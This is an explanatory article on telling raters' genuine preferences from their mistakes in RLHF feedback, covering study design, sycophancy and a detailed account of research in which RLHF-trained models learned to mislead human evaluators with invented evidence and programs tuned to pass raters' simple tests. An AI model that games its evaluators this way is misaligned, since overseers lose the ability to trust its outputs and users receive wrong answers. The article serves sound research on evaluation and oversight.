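# Separating raters' preferences from their mistakes by comparing naive and informed judgments

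## What the comparison is meant to find out

Comparing naive and informed judgments is a way to find out why people approve of flawed answers from a language model. A researcher asks people to judge an answer without some relevant fact, then collects judgments made with that fact, and checks whether the verdict changes. AI companies train their models on such judgments, and the training rewards whatever people approve of, including errors.

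Suppose a user is panicking about tomorrow's talk on the US Constitution and mentions in passing that the document dates from 1776. A warm, confident answer calms the user down, praises the plan for the talk and suggests opening with the 1776 date. A plain answer points out that the Constitution dates from 1787 and that 1776 is the year of the Declaration of Independence. A rater (anyone who judges model answers, whether a paid annotator, a study participant or a user clicking a thumbs-up) picks the warm one. The recorded verdict is the same whether the rater didn't know the date and missed the error, or saw the error and still thought that someone in a panic needed the kinder answer.

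### How a verdict becomes training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such verdicts to train models. Lambert (2025) describes the basic pipeline in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. Raters judge its answers, usually by picking the better of two. The developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices, and train the language model to produce answers that score well on it. The reward model saves labour. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human choices between pairs of video clips. An evaluator made these choices in less than an hour, while the robot completed about 70 hours of simulated practice that nobody had to watch in full.

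Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a difference in scores into a probability of winning a comparison:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose 70 out of 100 raters choose the warm answer about the Constitution over the plain one. A reward model that reproduces this share must score the warm answer ln(70/30), or about 0.85, higher. This calculation does not depend on why the 70 raters chose the warm answer.

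Later training can then exaggerate the majority's preference. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the standard objective, which rewards the language model for high-scoring answers but penalises it for drifting from its starting point. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(β × score) and rescales, where β measures how strongly the training favours higher scores. If the starting model gives our two answers equal odds, then β = 1 produces the warm answer 70% of the time and β = 5 produces it 98.6% of the time, which leaves the answer preferred by a sizeable minority of raters only 1.4%.

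Developers now use RLHF alongside other methods after a model's initial training. Lambert lists instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, which don't need a rater to judge whether an answer is right. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) accept that human feedback may become less central for this reason, but argue that it remains central to safety training, personalization and evaluation.

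### Three quantities and two gaps

To define a rater's mistake, we need to distinguish three rewards described in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The oracle reward is what the developers really want, such as a correct answer. In practice it usually comes from experts judging without a time limit, so it is itself an informed human verdict, and how far to trust it is a separate question. The human reward is the verdict an actual rater gives, usually alone and in a hurry. The proxy reward is the automatic score that drives the training, typically the reward model's output.

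Wen and colleagues' programming experiment illustrates the three rewards. A language model wrote Python solutions to problems with an average of 34 tests each, and the oracle reward was whether a program passed all of them. The human reward was the verdict of a student programmer who had ten minutes to inspect the program and run it. There were too few human ratings to fit a reward model, so the proxy was whether the program passed the two simplest tests. Wen and colleagues chose this proxy because raters in a pilot had relied on a few simple tests of their own. It correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as the raters correlated with one another (0.63). Actual correctness correlated with those verdicts at only 0.49, so a proxy that matches raters fairly well can also reproduce their mistakes.

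The human reward differs from the oracle reward when a rater makes a mistake, such as approving a wrong answer. The proxy reward differs from the human reward because of errors in the reward model, which may give a high score to an answer that raters would reject.

Reward-model errors occur even when raters make no mistakes. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues explain in *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) that raters see only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts and answers, so many different scoring functions fit their verdicts perfectly. Almost all of these functions misrepresent what the raters want on the cases they never saw. In a toy experiment in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), the reward model deviated significantly from the optimum even with an ideal annotator. The familiar symptom of such errors is overoptimization. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes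 how the reward model's score almost always keeps improving during training, while human approval improves at first and then often declines.

Comparing naive and informed judgments does not detect this kind of error, because both come from people and neither uses the reward model's score. Researchers can check for it by showing raters the highest-scoring answers and seeing whether they like them. Wen and colleagues regard exploiting only the proxy as the less harmful failure, since people who recognise a bad output can reject it. One of their examples is a summarizer that earlier researchers had trained on a simple automatic score, and whose summaries were barely readable.

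If the oracle reward means correctness, a rater can depart from it without making a mistake, by knowingly picking a kind answer with the wrong date. The gap between what developers want and what raters approve therefore has two possible sources, ignorance and preference, and comparing naive and informed judgments is an attempt to separate them. How much preference can affect a rating depends on the question. Wen and colleagues asked their raters only whether an answer was correct, whereas raters asked which of two answers is better can weigh kindness against accuracy however they like.

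### What each explanation predicts

A rater makes a naive judgment when they lack some information that bears on the answer's quality. A rater who has that information makes an informed judgment of the same answer. A judgment is informed only with respect to the specified information, so a rater who learns the date of the Constitution may still know nothing about public speaking. When the information comes from an aid such as an AI-written critique or a debate between two models, the judgment is an assisted judgment.

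The rater is then told that the Constitution dates from 1787. If they chose the warm answer by mistake, because they didn't know the date, they should switch to the plain answer, which is a reversal. If they already knew the date and chose the warm answer because they preferred kindness, they should keep their choice, which is persistence.

A group's votes can reflect both preferences and mistakes. If the 70 votes for the warm answer fall to 30 once everyone has the date, and nobody has switched the other way, then 40 votes probably depended on the missing fact and 30 on something else. Those 30 votes may not reflect considered preferences, since they show only that the missing date was not the reason for the choice. A rater might still choose the warm answer because of a second false belief, such as that a nervous speaker who hears a correction the night before will always do worse.

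Raters' comments sometimes show why they approved an answer. Wen and colleagues found that RLHF made wrong answers more convincing to raters. In the question-answering half of their study, a trained model used fabricated statistics to defend a wrong answer about the funding of open-access journals. The rater agreed, commenting that the statement and the statistics indicated that the answer was correct. This looks like purely a mistake, because the approval rested on the figures, and a rater who learned that they were invented would have little reason to approve the answer. But each rater saw a question only once, so the study didn't test this prediction.

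The same two explanations appear in research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user beyond what the facts warrant. Shapira and colleagues ask why raters would favour an answer that endorses a user's false belief. A rater may find the supportive answer more pleasant without sharing the belief, or may share the belief and favour the answer that matches it, which the researchers call self-agreement. Telling raters the correct fact should remove self-agreement but not the preference for supportive answers.

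Shapira and colleagues suggest a different way to separate preferences from mistakes. If much of the bias comes from raters favoring answers that agree with their own views, it should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, and weaker when somebody else does. They offer this as a conjecture, which their own measurements neither confirm nor refute. For each of a set of prompts containing a user's error, they generated 64 answers that went along with the error and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. But these scores are only a proxy for raters' judgments, so the higher average could come from raters who didn't recognize the error, raters who recognized it but favored agreement anyway, or the reward model's own error.

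Asking more naive raters and checking whether they agree does not help much. Averaging removes errors that differ from person to person, but not a misconception that everyone shares. If 90 out of 100 raters believe that the Constitution dates from 1776, their agreement shows only how common the belief is. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises a related concern that working conditions can change a rater's state during annotation and so distort the labels, and that this bias may be correlated across raters.

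### Why the difference matters in practice

If the verdict was a mistake, the solution is to inform the raters better, with more time, the source text, expert knowledge or a critique of the answer. An early case occurred in OpenAI's 2017 work, when a robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned instead to hold its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The evaluators had the right goal but could not judge depth from the video. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene as a depth cue and report that this addressed the problem.

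If the verdict was a preference, better information will not change it, and someone has to decide whether to train on it. It seems reasonable to train a model to satisfy a liking for gentle delivery, but much less reasonable to train it to satisfy a liking for being told one is right when one is wrong. A developer who takes raters' mistakes for preferences will teach the model errors in the name of respecting people's tastes. The opposite confusion may lead a developer to remove warmth that users had good reason to want.

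The developer may not need to know why raters favored agreement. Shapira and colleagues derive a correction that subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief, and the formula is the same whether raters missed the error or knowingly indulged it. For plain matters of fact, this is a serious alternative. But it requires a reliable detector of agreement, and they concede that any practical detector would be noisy and that a model trained against it might learn to exploit its errors. The developer must also know which beliefs are false, and must decide in advance to overrule raters who knowingly preferred the agreeing answer.

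That last step is harder to justify outside plain matters of fact. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to measure how much the answers in three datasets of human choices agreed with the user. They calculated a margin by taking the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer and subtracting the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The margin was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF (a dataset from the AI company Anthropic), 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, and it was often largest where agreement was appropriate. For moral and interpersonal claims that the grader classed as invalid, however, the margin was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, an open website where users vote on pairs of answers, and −2.3 in Community Alignment, which sampled annotators in five countries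 to study diverse values.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose either collecting the preference data differently or rebalancing it before training. Which is better for the Arena votes depends on whether the voters thought those claims were sound, and nobody can tell that from naive verdicts. If they did, informing them might shrink the margin. If they did not, rebalancing would overrule them rather than correct an error, though overruling them may well be right. With a moral claim, there may also be no single missing fact to supply.

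A rating may also reflect something other than a preference or a mistake. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some ratings express no opinion. In PRISM, a dataset of human ratings of model answers, one annotator scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Other ratings express a view that the person formed on the spot from whatever seemed salient. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 PRISM cases in which an annotator had scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart. They judged that the annotator had no opinion in 25 cases and had formed a view on the spot in 14. They chose these cases because the scores were inconsistent, so the proportions do not apply to ratings in general. They also describe raters who hold steady views but understand the question differently. For example, one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative,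 while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

They recommend discarding or down-weighting the empty ratings, improving how questions are asked where people construct their views on the spot, and fixing the instructions where people read them differently. These problems complicate the comparison of naive and informed judgments. The annotator who rated "Hello" might well have reversed the rating if asked again, with or without new information. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean supportive may keep choosing the warm answer despite its wrong date until somebody rewrites the instructions.

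## Designing the comparison so that a changed verdict means something

A rater may switch to the plain answer after learning the date of the Constitution because the date revealed a mistake, because a second look would have changed the rater's mind anyway, or because the researcher seemed to want the switch. Telling these explanations apart depends on what the researcher decides before anyone judges an answer: which answers to test, what information to give, whether the same people judge twice, and which control groups to add.

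### Choosing the answers and the information

Results are easiest to interpret when the two answers in a pair differ on one settled fact, because the researcher then knows which answer the fact supports. In some pairs, the flattering answer should be the accurate one. Otherwise raters soon learn to switch to the plainer answer whenever they see a correction, which they can do without thinking about the fact.

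Raters should also have a clear preference between the answers, because weak preferences flip easily. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, where one answer drew on stored details about them and the other did not. Ten of them came back three days later and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). They did so in 34 of the 46 comparisons (74%) where they had first called an answer "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (59%) where they had called it "slightly better". The researchers then trained and tested their reward model only on the "much better" verdicts. A study of flattery could do the same, but its results would not cover mild preferences, and a mild preference that most raters share still affects a reward model.

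If a study tests the answers that fooled the most people in a pilot, approval of those answers will tend to fall the next time even if raters learn nothing new, because part of a high pilot score is luck.

It is better to give raters a fact, such as that the Constitution dates from 1787, than a verdict, such as "Answer A is wrong". Raters still have to work out what the fact means for the two answers, whereas the verdict amounts to an instruction. It also helps to give one fact at a time. If the note adds that nervous speakers usually cope well with a late correction, either piece of information could have caused a reversal. A note that the talk went badly would be worse still, because people tend to mark down a decision that turned out badly even when it was sensible at the time (outcome bias).

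### The same raters twice, or separate groups once

In a between-group design, some raters judge the answers without the information and others judge them with it. In a within-rater design, the same raters do both. Charness, Gneezy and Kuhn (2012), in *Experimental methods*, describe experiments in economics and psychology where the two designs led to the same conclusion and others where they didn't, so the choice of design can affect the result.

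With separate groups, each rater gives only one verdict, so no earlier verdict can influence it. But this design shows only the net change. Suppose 120 of 200 naive raters choose the warm answer and 54 of 200 informed raters do. Perhaps the date would have moved 66 of the naive raters to the plain answer and none to the warm one, leaving 54 who stick with the warm answer. Or perhaps it would have moved 100 to the plain answer and 34 to the warm one, leaving only 20 who stick with it. This is a serious limitation, because the purpose of the comparison is to find out who persists.

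A within-rater design shows every individual switch and needs fewer people, because each rater's first verdict serves as a baseline for the second. But giving the first verdict may change the second. It may draw attention to things the rater would otherwise have ignored (priming). The rater may also want to appear consistent, or may guess what the study is about and answer accordingly (a demand effect).

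Political scientists have tested whether asking people a question twice, instead of once, changes the effects measured in opinion surveys. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, ran six experiments and found no significant difference. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, studied 13,163 American adults in three samples, running six experiments in each, and found that asking twice shrank the average effect by about 20% (95% confidence interval 11.5% to 28.5%).

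One of their experiments closely resembles a comparison of naive and informed judgments. Some respondents learned that foreign aid makes up about 1% of the US federal budget, and everyone then rated their support for it on a scale from 0 to 1. In the sample from Prolific, an online survey panel, learning the fact raised support by 0.111 among people who answered only once, and by 0.068 among people who had already given an opinion. The effect was also smaller among people who had already given an opinion in the other two samples, by 26% and 12%, but those differences were small enough to be due to chance.

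Jordan and colleagues still recommend asking respondents twice for most purposes, because it cut the standard errors by about half, about as much as quadrupling the number of respondents would. A later account of the same experiments, *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, recommends it slightly less broadly, for "many" uses.

The recommendation needs a caveat when the aim is to separate preferences from mistakes. Because the shrinkage is towards no change, raters seem to keep their verdicts more often than they otherwise would, which makes some mistakes look like preferences. The figure comes from political opinions and may not carry over to AI answers. If it did, a fact that would really move 50 raters in 100 would appear to move only 40, and the other 10 would be miscounted as knowingly preferring the wrong answer.

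A third option is to mix the designs. Raters can't unlearn the date of the Constitution, so their informed judgment of a given answer has to come second, but the order can vary across answers. Half the raters judge a history answer with a note and then a chemistry answer without one, while the other half judge the history answer without a note and the chemistry answer with one. The danger is carryover, since a rater who has just learned that a confident history answer was wrong may distrust the chemistry answer too.

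*Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) works out how much error carryover causes. Carryover cancels out if it is the same on average for both orders. If it differs, the estimate from the second round is off by the whole difference, and the average of the two rounds is off by half of it. Suppose a note lowers approval of a wrong answer by 40 points, and lingering suspicion lowers approval of the next answer, which has no note, by 10. The estimated effect will then be 30 points in the second round and 35 points when averaged over both rounds.

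Liu and Zhang advise against the common practice of testing for carryover and combining the rounds if the test finds nothing. Their reason is that, under mild conditions, the test is less able to detect carryover than the first round is to detect the effect itself. When they simulated carryover in survey data by subtracting 0.20 scale points from some of the second-round answers, the test missed it. They recommend arguing in advance why carryover should be equal and reporting how large a difference would overturn the conclusion. The first round remains a valid between-group comparison whatever happens in the second.

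### What can pass for a reversal or a persistence

Raters sometimes reverse a verdict even when they have learned nothing new. A control group that judges the same answers again, after the same delay but with no new information, measures how often this happens. Even attentive raters can be inconsistent. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two answers were. When they saw some pairs again after a long delay, with the order reversed, they repeated their exact score for overall similarity in only 16 of 24 cases. They were evidently paying attention, since they gave the maximum score in 46 of 48 ratings when the researchers inserted pairs of identical answers.

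*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) offers a consistency check that doesn't require anyone to judge a pair twice. A rater who prefers the first of three sentences to the second, and the second to the third, should not prefer the third to the first. Such a cycle is a sign of inconsistency, unless the rater changed criteria between comparisons, for example from grammar to fluency. The check is less sensitive than repeating a comparison. Someone who tossed a coin for every judgment would produce a cycle only a quarter of the time, but would contradict themselves half the time if asked to repeat a comparison. The check also gives no switching rate to subtract from the rate among informed raters, so it can screen raters but cannot replace the control group.

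The rater may also have changed between the two judgments. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* treats each label as a record of a judgment under particular conditions, and suggests that raters under sustained strain may come to favour answers that offer immediate, unconditional validation. With only one label per item, we cannot distinguish this shift from a preference for the answer. Suppose 20% of the labels come from raters under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating answer. The overall share of labels favouring that answer then rises by 0.20 × 0.15, or 3 percentage points, and collecting more labels under the same conditions will not correct this.

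Those values are illustrative, and the paper presents a hypothesis and an audit plan but no data from raters. Still, its practical advice is sound. Researchers should keep rater identities and timestamps so they can look for drift within a session, and they should run the informed and control groups at the same time. If one group works in the morning and the other at the end of a long shift, the difference between their judgments could be due to when they worked.

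Deference can also cause false reversals. Paid annotators have a reason to please whoever supplies the correction, and even a volunteer may assume that the researcher wouldn't mention the date unless it ought to change something. Researchers can measure this by telling some raters who chose the correct answer that it is wrong, in the same format and from the same source as the true correction. If these raters switch more often than raters who are simply asked again, the extra switching can't be due to the note being true. The researcher has to tell the misled raters the truth afterwards and keep their misled verdicts out of any training data.

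A gentler control is a placebo, a true but irrelevant note, such as one saying that the delegates signed the Constitution in Philadelphia. If raters who read it change their verdicts more often than raters who get no note, then receiving a note itself prompts raters to reconsider. The placebo cannot replace the false correction, because it gives raters no correction to defer to.

A verdict can also persist for reasons other than preference. A rater who has committed to the warm answer may keep it to seem consistent and avoid admitting an error. Hiding the earlier choice helps only if the rater has forgotten it, but people do forget. In three of the experiments by Jordan and colleagues, 50% of respondents whose answers had changed said that their view was the same as before, and 11% reported a change in the wrong direction. In experiments on choice blindness, people even defend choices they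 never made. The shrinkage was concentrated among respondents who correctly reported whether they had changed, as one would expect if the wish to seem consistent were the cause. The researchers call this only suggestive, because they asked about change after giving the information, which itself affected who answered correctly.

Putting other questions between the two judgments did not help in those surveys. Each extra item was associated with an effect a little over 1% smaller. A better control is a group that reads the fact before judging for the first time. These raters have no earlier verdict to defend, so if they choose the warm answer less often than raters who learned the fact afterwards, some of the latter are probably keeping their first verdict because they had already committed to it.

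A rater may also persist out of disbelief. Someone who is sure that the Constitution dates from 1776, and who takes the note for a mistake or a trick, has not made an informed judgment in any useful sense. The simplest check is to ask raters afterwards what year the document dates from. But excluding those who give the wrong year and comparing the rest with the control group is risky, because the remaining raters are no longer a random selection. A cleaner approach is to randomly assign some raters to read a bare sentence and others to also see a photograph of the document's closing lines, which give the year. If fewer raters persist when they see the photograph, disbelief explains some of the persistence among those who read only the sentence.

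### A worked example

In an invented example, 600 raters see the two answers about the Constitution and choose the one they think is better. The researcher has divided them at random into three groups of 200, and in each group 120 choose the flattering wrong answer and 80 choose the correct one. (Real groups would not match so closely.) Before everyone judges the same pair again, one group learns the truth, another gets no new information, and the third reads a false claim that the correct answer is wrong.

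| Before the second judgment | Switched from the flattering answer | Switched from the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Raters learn the truth | 70 of 120 (58.3%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |
| Raters get no new information | 15 of 120 (12.5%) | 12 of 80 (15%) |
| Raters read a false correction | not used | 24 of 80 (30%) |

Among raters who first chose the flattering answer, 58.3% switched after learning the truth. But 12.5% switched when the researcher asked again without giving them new information, so the effect of the information is 58.3 − 12.5 = 45.8 percentage points. This baseline has to come from the same study. If raters had been as changeable as those in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where 32% did not favour the same answer again, the effect would be about 26 points.

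Deference may account for some of the 45.8 points. Among raters who first chose the correct answer, 30% abandoned it after a false correction and 15% abandoned it when merely asked again, so the false correction added 15 points. If the raters who had chosen the flattering answer were equally deferential, deference would explain 15 of the 45.8 points and the fact itself about 31.

The 31-point estimate depends heavily on that assumption. The raters who chose the correct answer probably include more people who know the date, and those people should be harder to mislead. Raters who chose the wrong answer may defer more readily, in which case 31 points is too high. But a rater who doesn't know the date may reasonably trust the researcher and believe a false note as readily as a true one. That rater switches because of a belief about the date, not to please anyone, and subtracting such switches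 makes the estimate too low. It seems best to report both 46 and 31 and explain the assumption behind the subtraction.

Chance adds further uncertainty. With groups of this size, the 95% interval around the information effect runs from about 35 to 56 points. The deference estimate rests on fewer raters and could be from about 2 to 28, so the remainder could be between about 14 and 47. A researcher who expects to subtract deference should recruit more raters who will start with the correct answer.

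McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, checks whether the changes within one group lean in one direction. It ignores everyone who kept their verdict and compares the two kinds of switch. If learning the truth had no tendency to push raters either way, the 74 switches in that group should split roughly evenly, at about 37 each. They actually split 70 to 4. The test statistic is the squared difference divided by the total:

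(70 − 4)² / (70 + 4) = 58.9

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so this is overwhelming evidence of a shift. For the raters who were merely asked again, the figure is (15 − 12)² / (15 + 12) = 0.33, which is no evidence of a shift at all. (With fewer than about 25 switches, an exact calculation from the binomial distribution is safer.)

The low figure reflects changes that nearly cancelled out, as twenty-seven raters in that group changed their verdicts. The high figure does not show that the fact itself changed raters' verdicts, since a group of purely deferential raters would produce an equally lopsided split. The test also treats each rater's two verdicts on a pair as independent of all other verdicts, so a study in which every rater judges twenty pairs needs a version that allows for correlation between the same rater's verdicts. McNemar's test can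 establish that a group moved, but only the comparison between groups can suggest why.

The 50 raters out of 120 who kept the flattering answer after learning the truth may genuinely prefer it, but some may not believe the date, and others may be standing by their first choice. Suppose another 200 raters learned the date before judging, and 40 of them chose the flattering answer. In the group that learned it afterwards, 54 ended up with that answer (the 50 who kept it and the 4 who switched to it), so commitment to a first choice might explain about 14 of them. Some of the rest may have another fact wrong, or may have taken "better" to mean "more comforting".

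The number of raters who really prefer the warm answer could also be higher than 50. Some of the 70 who switched may have known the date all along and liked the warm answer anyway, then switched because they thought the researcher wanted them to. To find out which of the 50 really prefer the warm answer, the researcher has to ask them follow-up questions, starting with whether they believe the date.

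## Measuring how often raters approve wrong answers, before and after training

When researchers ask raters only whether an answer is correct and pay them for judging accurately, a rater who approves a wrong answer has almost certainly made a mistake. The share of wrong answers that raters judge to be correct is called the false positive rate. Comparing this rate before and after training shows whether the training makes a model's errors harder to spot. Developers more often look at overall approval, which can rise by the same amount for different reasons.

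### What a rise in approval can mean

Overall approval combines the verdicts on correct answers with the verdicts on wrong ones:

approval = (share correct × approval of correct answers) + (share wrong × false positive rate)

Suppose a model gives 50 correct answers and 50 wrong ones, and raters approve 40 of the correct answers and 15 of the wrong ones, for an approval rate of 55%. After training, the rate is 68%. The table gives three hypothetical explanations for the increase.

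| | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Approval | Raters' errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 of 50 (80%) | 15 of 50 (30%) | 55% | 25 |
| The model improves | 61 of 76 (80%) | 7 of 24 (30%) | 68% | 22 |
| Raters become more lenient | 45 of 50 (90%) | 23 of 50 (46%) | 68% | 28 |
| Raters discriminate worse | 40 of 50 (80%) | 28 of 50 (56%) | 68% | 38 |

A developer who sees only the 68% would think the model had improved in all three cases, although it gives more correct answers in only one of them.

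The false positive rate rises in both of the last two rows, so it cannot distinguish leniency from poor discrimination by itself. Lenient raters approve more of everything, whereas raters who discriminate worse approve more wrong answers without approving more correct ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise, summarizes the difference in a single number:

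d′ = z(approval of correct answers) − z(false positive rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The raters before training have a d′ of 1.37. The lenient raters have almost the same d′, 1.38, so they can tell right answers from wrong ones as well as before and have only lowered their standard for approval. For the raters who are worse at telling them apart, d′ falls to 0.69.

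The number of errors is a less reliable guide, because it depends on how many answers are correct. Leniency adds three errors in the table, but if 90 of the 100 answers were correct, the same lenient raters would make about 14 errors, compared with 21 for the raters before training.

The false positive rate can also rise because a model has improved. Suppose 30 of the 50 wrong answers contain obvious errors and raters approve 6 of them, while the other 20 contain subtle errors and raters approve 12. The false positive rate is 18 out of 50, or 36%. If training corrects 20 of the answers with obvious errors, raters will approve about 2 of the remaining 10, plus the same 12 with subtle errors. The rate rises to 14 out of 30, or 47%, although no wrong answer has become more convincing. To avoid this problem, researchers can compare the two versions of the model only on questions that both get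 wrong.

### Raters before and after training

Wen and colleagues made this comparison in both halves of their study. The reading half used QuALITY, a dataset of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Three to five people with no time limit had determined the correct answer to each question. Wen and colleagues kept only that answer and the most popular wrong one. The model had to choose between them and write an argument for its choice.

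For the reading task, the researchers first trained Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta, to imitate answers and arguments from earlier work. They then trained it with proximal policy optimization, a common RLHF algorithm, in two separate runs with different reward models. One reward model was trained on human verdicts on arguments of this kind, from an earlier study of debate. The other was trained on the votes of Chatbot Arena users, so it reflected what people like in general conversation. The programming task was a third setup, which started from the similarly small Deepseek-Coder-7B.

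Thirty-five freelancers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, judged the reading answers. They had three minutes to consult the passage, read the argument and decide which answer was correct. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. The researchers had hired 45 people for the reading task and 20 for the programming task, then removed the weakest after ten practice items. In the reading task they were especially careful to remove people who blindly agreed with the model, so the remaining raters were probably harder to fool than ordinary annotators.

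Raters were also paid more for correct judgments. Each reading judgment earned $3 if it was correct and $1.50 if it was wrong. Raters stated their confidence that an answer was correct as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and Wen and colleagues counted anything above 50% as approval. Programmers who gave a verdict with full confidence earned $9 if it was correct and $1 if it was wrong. Unsure programmers earned $2, the same as for a wrong verdict at the milder level of confidence, so a guess could pay less than admitting doubt only if it was made with full confidence. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage noncommittal answers, and they warn against reading the confidence levels as true probabilities.

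Each dataset supplied 250 questions. On 200 of these, the starting and trained models were either both right or both wrong, in balanced numbers. On the other 50, only one was right. The researchers reweighted the raters' verdicts to estimate approval and errors for the models' ordinary mix of answers, but calculated the false positive rate only on questions that both models got wrong. Raters didn't know which model had produced an answer.

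| Setup | False positive rate | Raters' error rate | Change in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from verdicts on arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming, reward from two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 points |

The false positive rate rose by 24.1, 23.5 and 18.3 percentage points, while the models' correctness hardly improved. In the first setup, the raters' final error rate was 58.5%, which is worse than chance.

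The exact sizes of these rises are uncertain. If each false positive rate comes from about 100 questions, with one independent verdict per answer, the 95% interval around each rise is about 13 points either way. The programming rise could then be anywhere from 5 to 32 points. Wen and colleagues also checked whether a few gullible raters were responsible. Error rates rose for 71% of raters in the first setup (p = 0.003), 76% in the second (p = 0.003) and 90% in the third (p = 0.049). The third result is barely under the usual threshold of 0.05 and is based on ten people.

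Were the raters more lenient, or worse at telling right from wrong? The published changes allow a rough answer. Raters make an error when they approve a wrong answer or reject a correct one. A little algebra then gives the correct answers that raters approved, as a share of all answers:

correct and approved = (approval − error rate + share correct) / 2

In the Chatbot Arena setup, approval rose by 9.4 points, the raters' error rate rose by 7.4 and Wen and colleagues report that correctness fell by 1.8. The share of answers that were both correct and approved therefore rose by (9.4 − 7.4 − 1.8) / 2, or 0.1 points. The other 9.3 points of the rise in approval came from wrong answers. In the programming setup, approval and errors rose almost equally, which implies the same pattern if correctness barely changed. If correctness also barely changed in the first reading setup, the share of answers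 that were both correct and approved fell there by nearly 5 points. If raters had only become more lenient, they would have approved noticeably more correct answers, so most of the change came from raters getting worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

Raters making less effort doesn't seem to explain the change either. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. The evidence is weaker for the reading task, where raters used the full three minutes for both models. The time limit would have hidden any difference in how long they wanted to spend.

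### Why the wrong answers were convincing

Raters wrote short explanations of their verdicts, which Wen and colleagues used to work out what had fooled them. Both reading models invented evidence, but the starting model's was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, whereas the trained model's looked like real support. The starting model also contradicted itself. In one case, a rater noticed that it began by defending one answer and ended by supporting the other. The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and their faulty causal reasoning was harder to spot.

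Real quotations could also mislead raters. One question asked whether the Belphins, who govern Earth in a science-fiction story, are robots or aliens. Both models chose the wrong answer, aliens, and quoted the story in support. A rater objected that the starting model's quotation did not show that the Belphins weren't robots. The rater who saw the trained model's quotation thought it gave enough evidence. Checking that the quotation was in the story would not have exposed the error, because the rater needed to know what the rest of the story said.

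In the programming task, the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first test that a rater wrote, while the trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five of the rater's tests. On one problem, the starting model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests and the trained model's passed only 26.8%, but the rater caught the error in the starting model's program and approved the trained model's.

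One might expect this from a reward based on two simple tests. Raters rarely tested programs with large numbers or complicated text, so a program could pass their tests without solving the general problem. The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more branching paths, which made their logic harder to follow and left raters more dependent on testing. These programs also contained fewer of the mistakes that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

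To test whether the imperfect reward was responsible, the researchers also trained models directly on correctness and asked people to judge the answers to 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. In the programming task, raters also became more confident, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely.

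The reading result is more ambiguous. Training on correctness rewarded only the choice of answer, not the quality of the argument, so the arguments were generally unconvincing and many raters chose "unsure", which counted as non-approval. Some of the improvement in the false positive rate may therefore come from raters who couldn't tell whether the answer was right. That is safer than being fooled, but it doesn't mean they recognised the error.

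Wen and colleagues tested whether a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity, could detect misleading answers without relying on raters. The probe did little better than guessing on programs from the model they had trained. An earlier version of the method had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a different model, which researchers had deliberately trained to write them when a trigger appeared.

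### Whether ordinary training produces such answers

Wen and colleagues presented their study in 2025 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which covers machine learning, and described the training as a standard RLHF pipeline. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenged that description in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published in ICLR's 2026 blog track. After inspecting the code, they argued that serious bugs had made the training unrealistic. They accept that optimizing for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people, but argue that this experiment reveals little about how often ordinary training with paid annotators has that effect.

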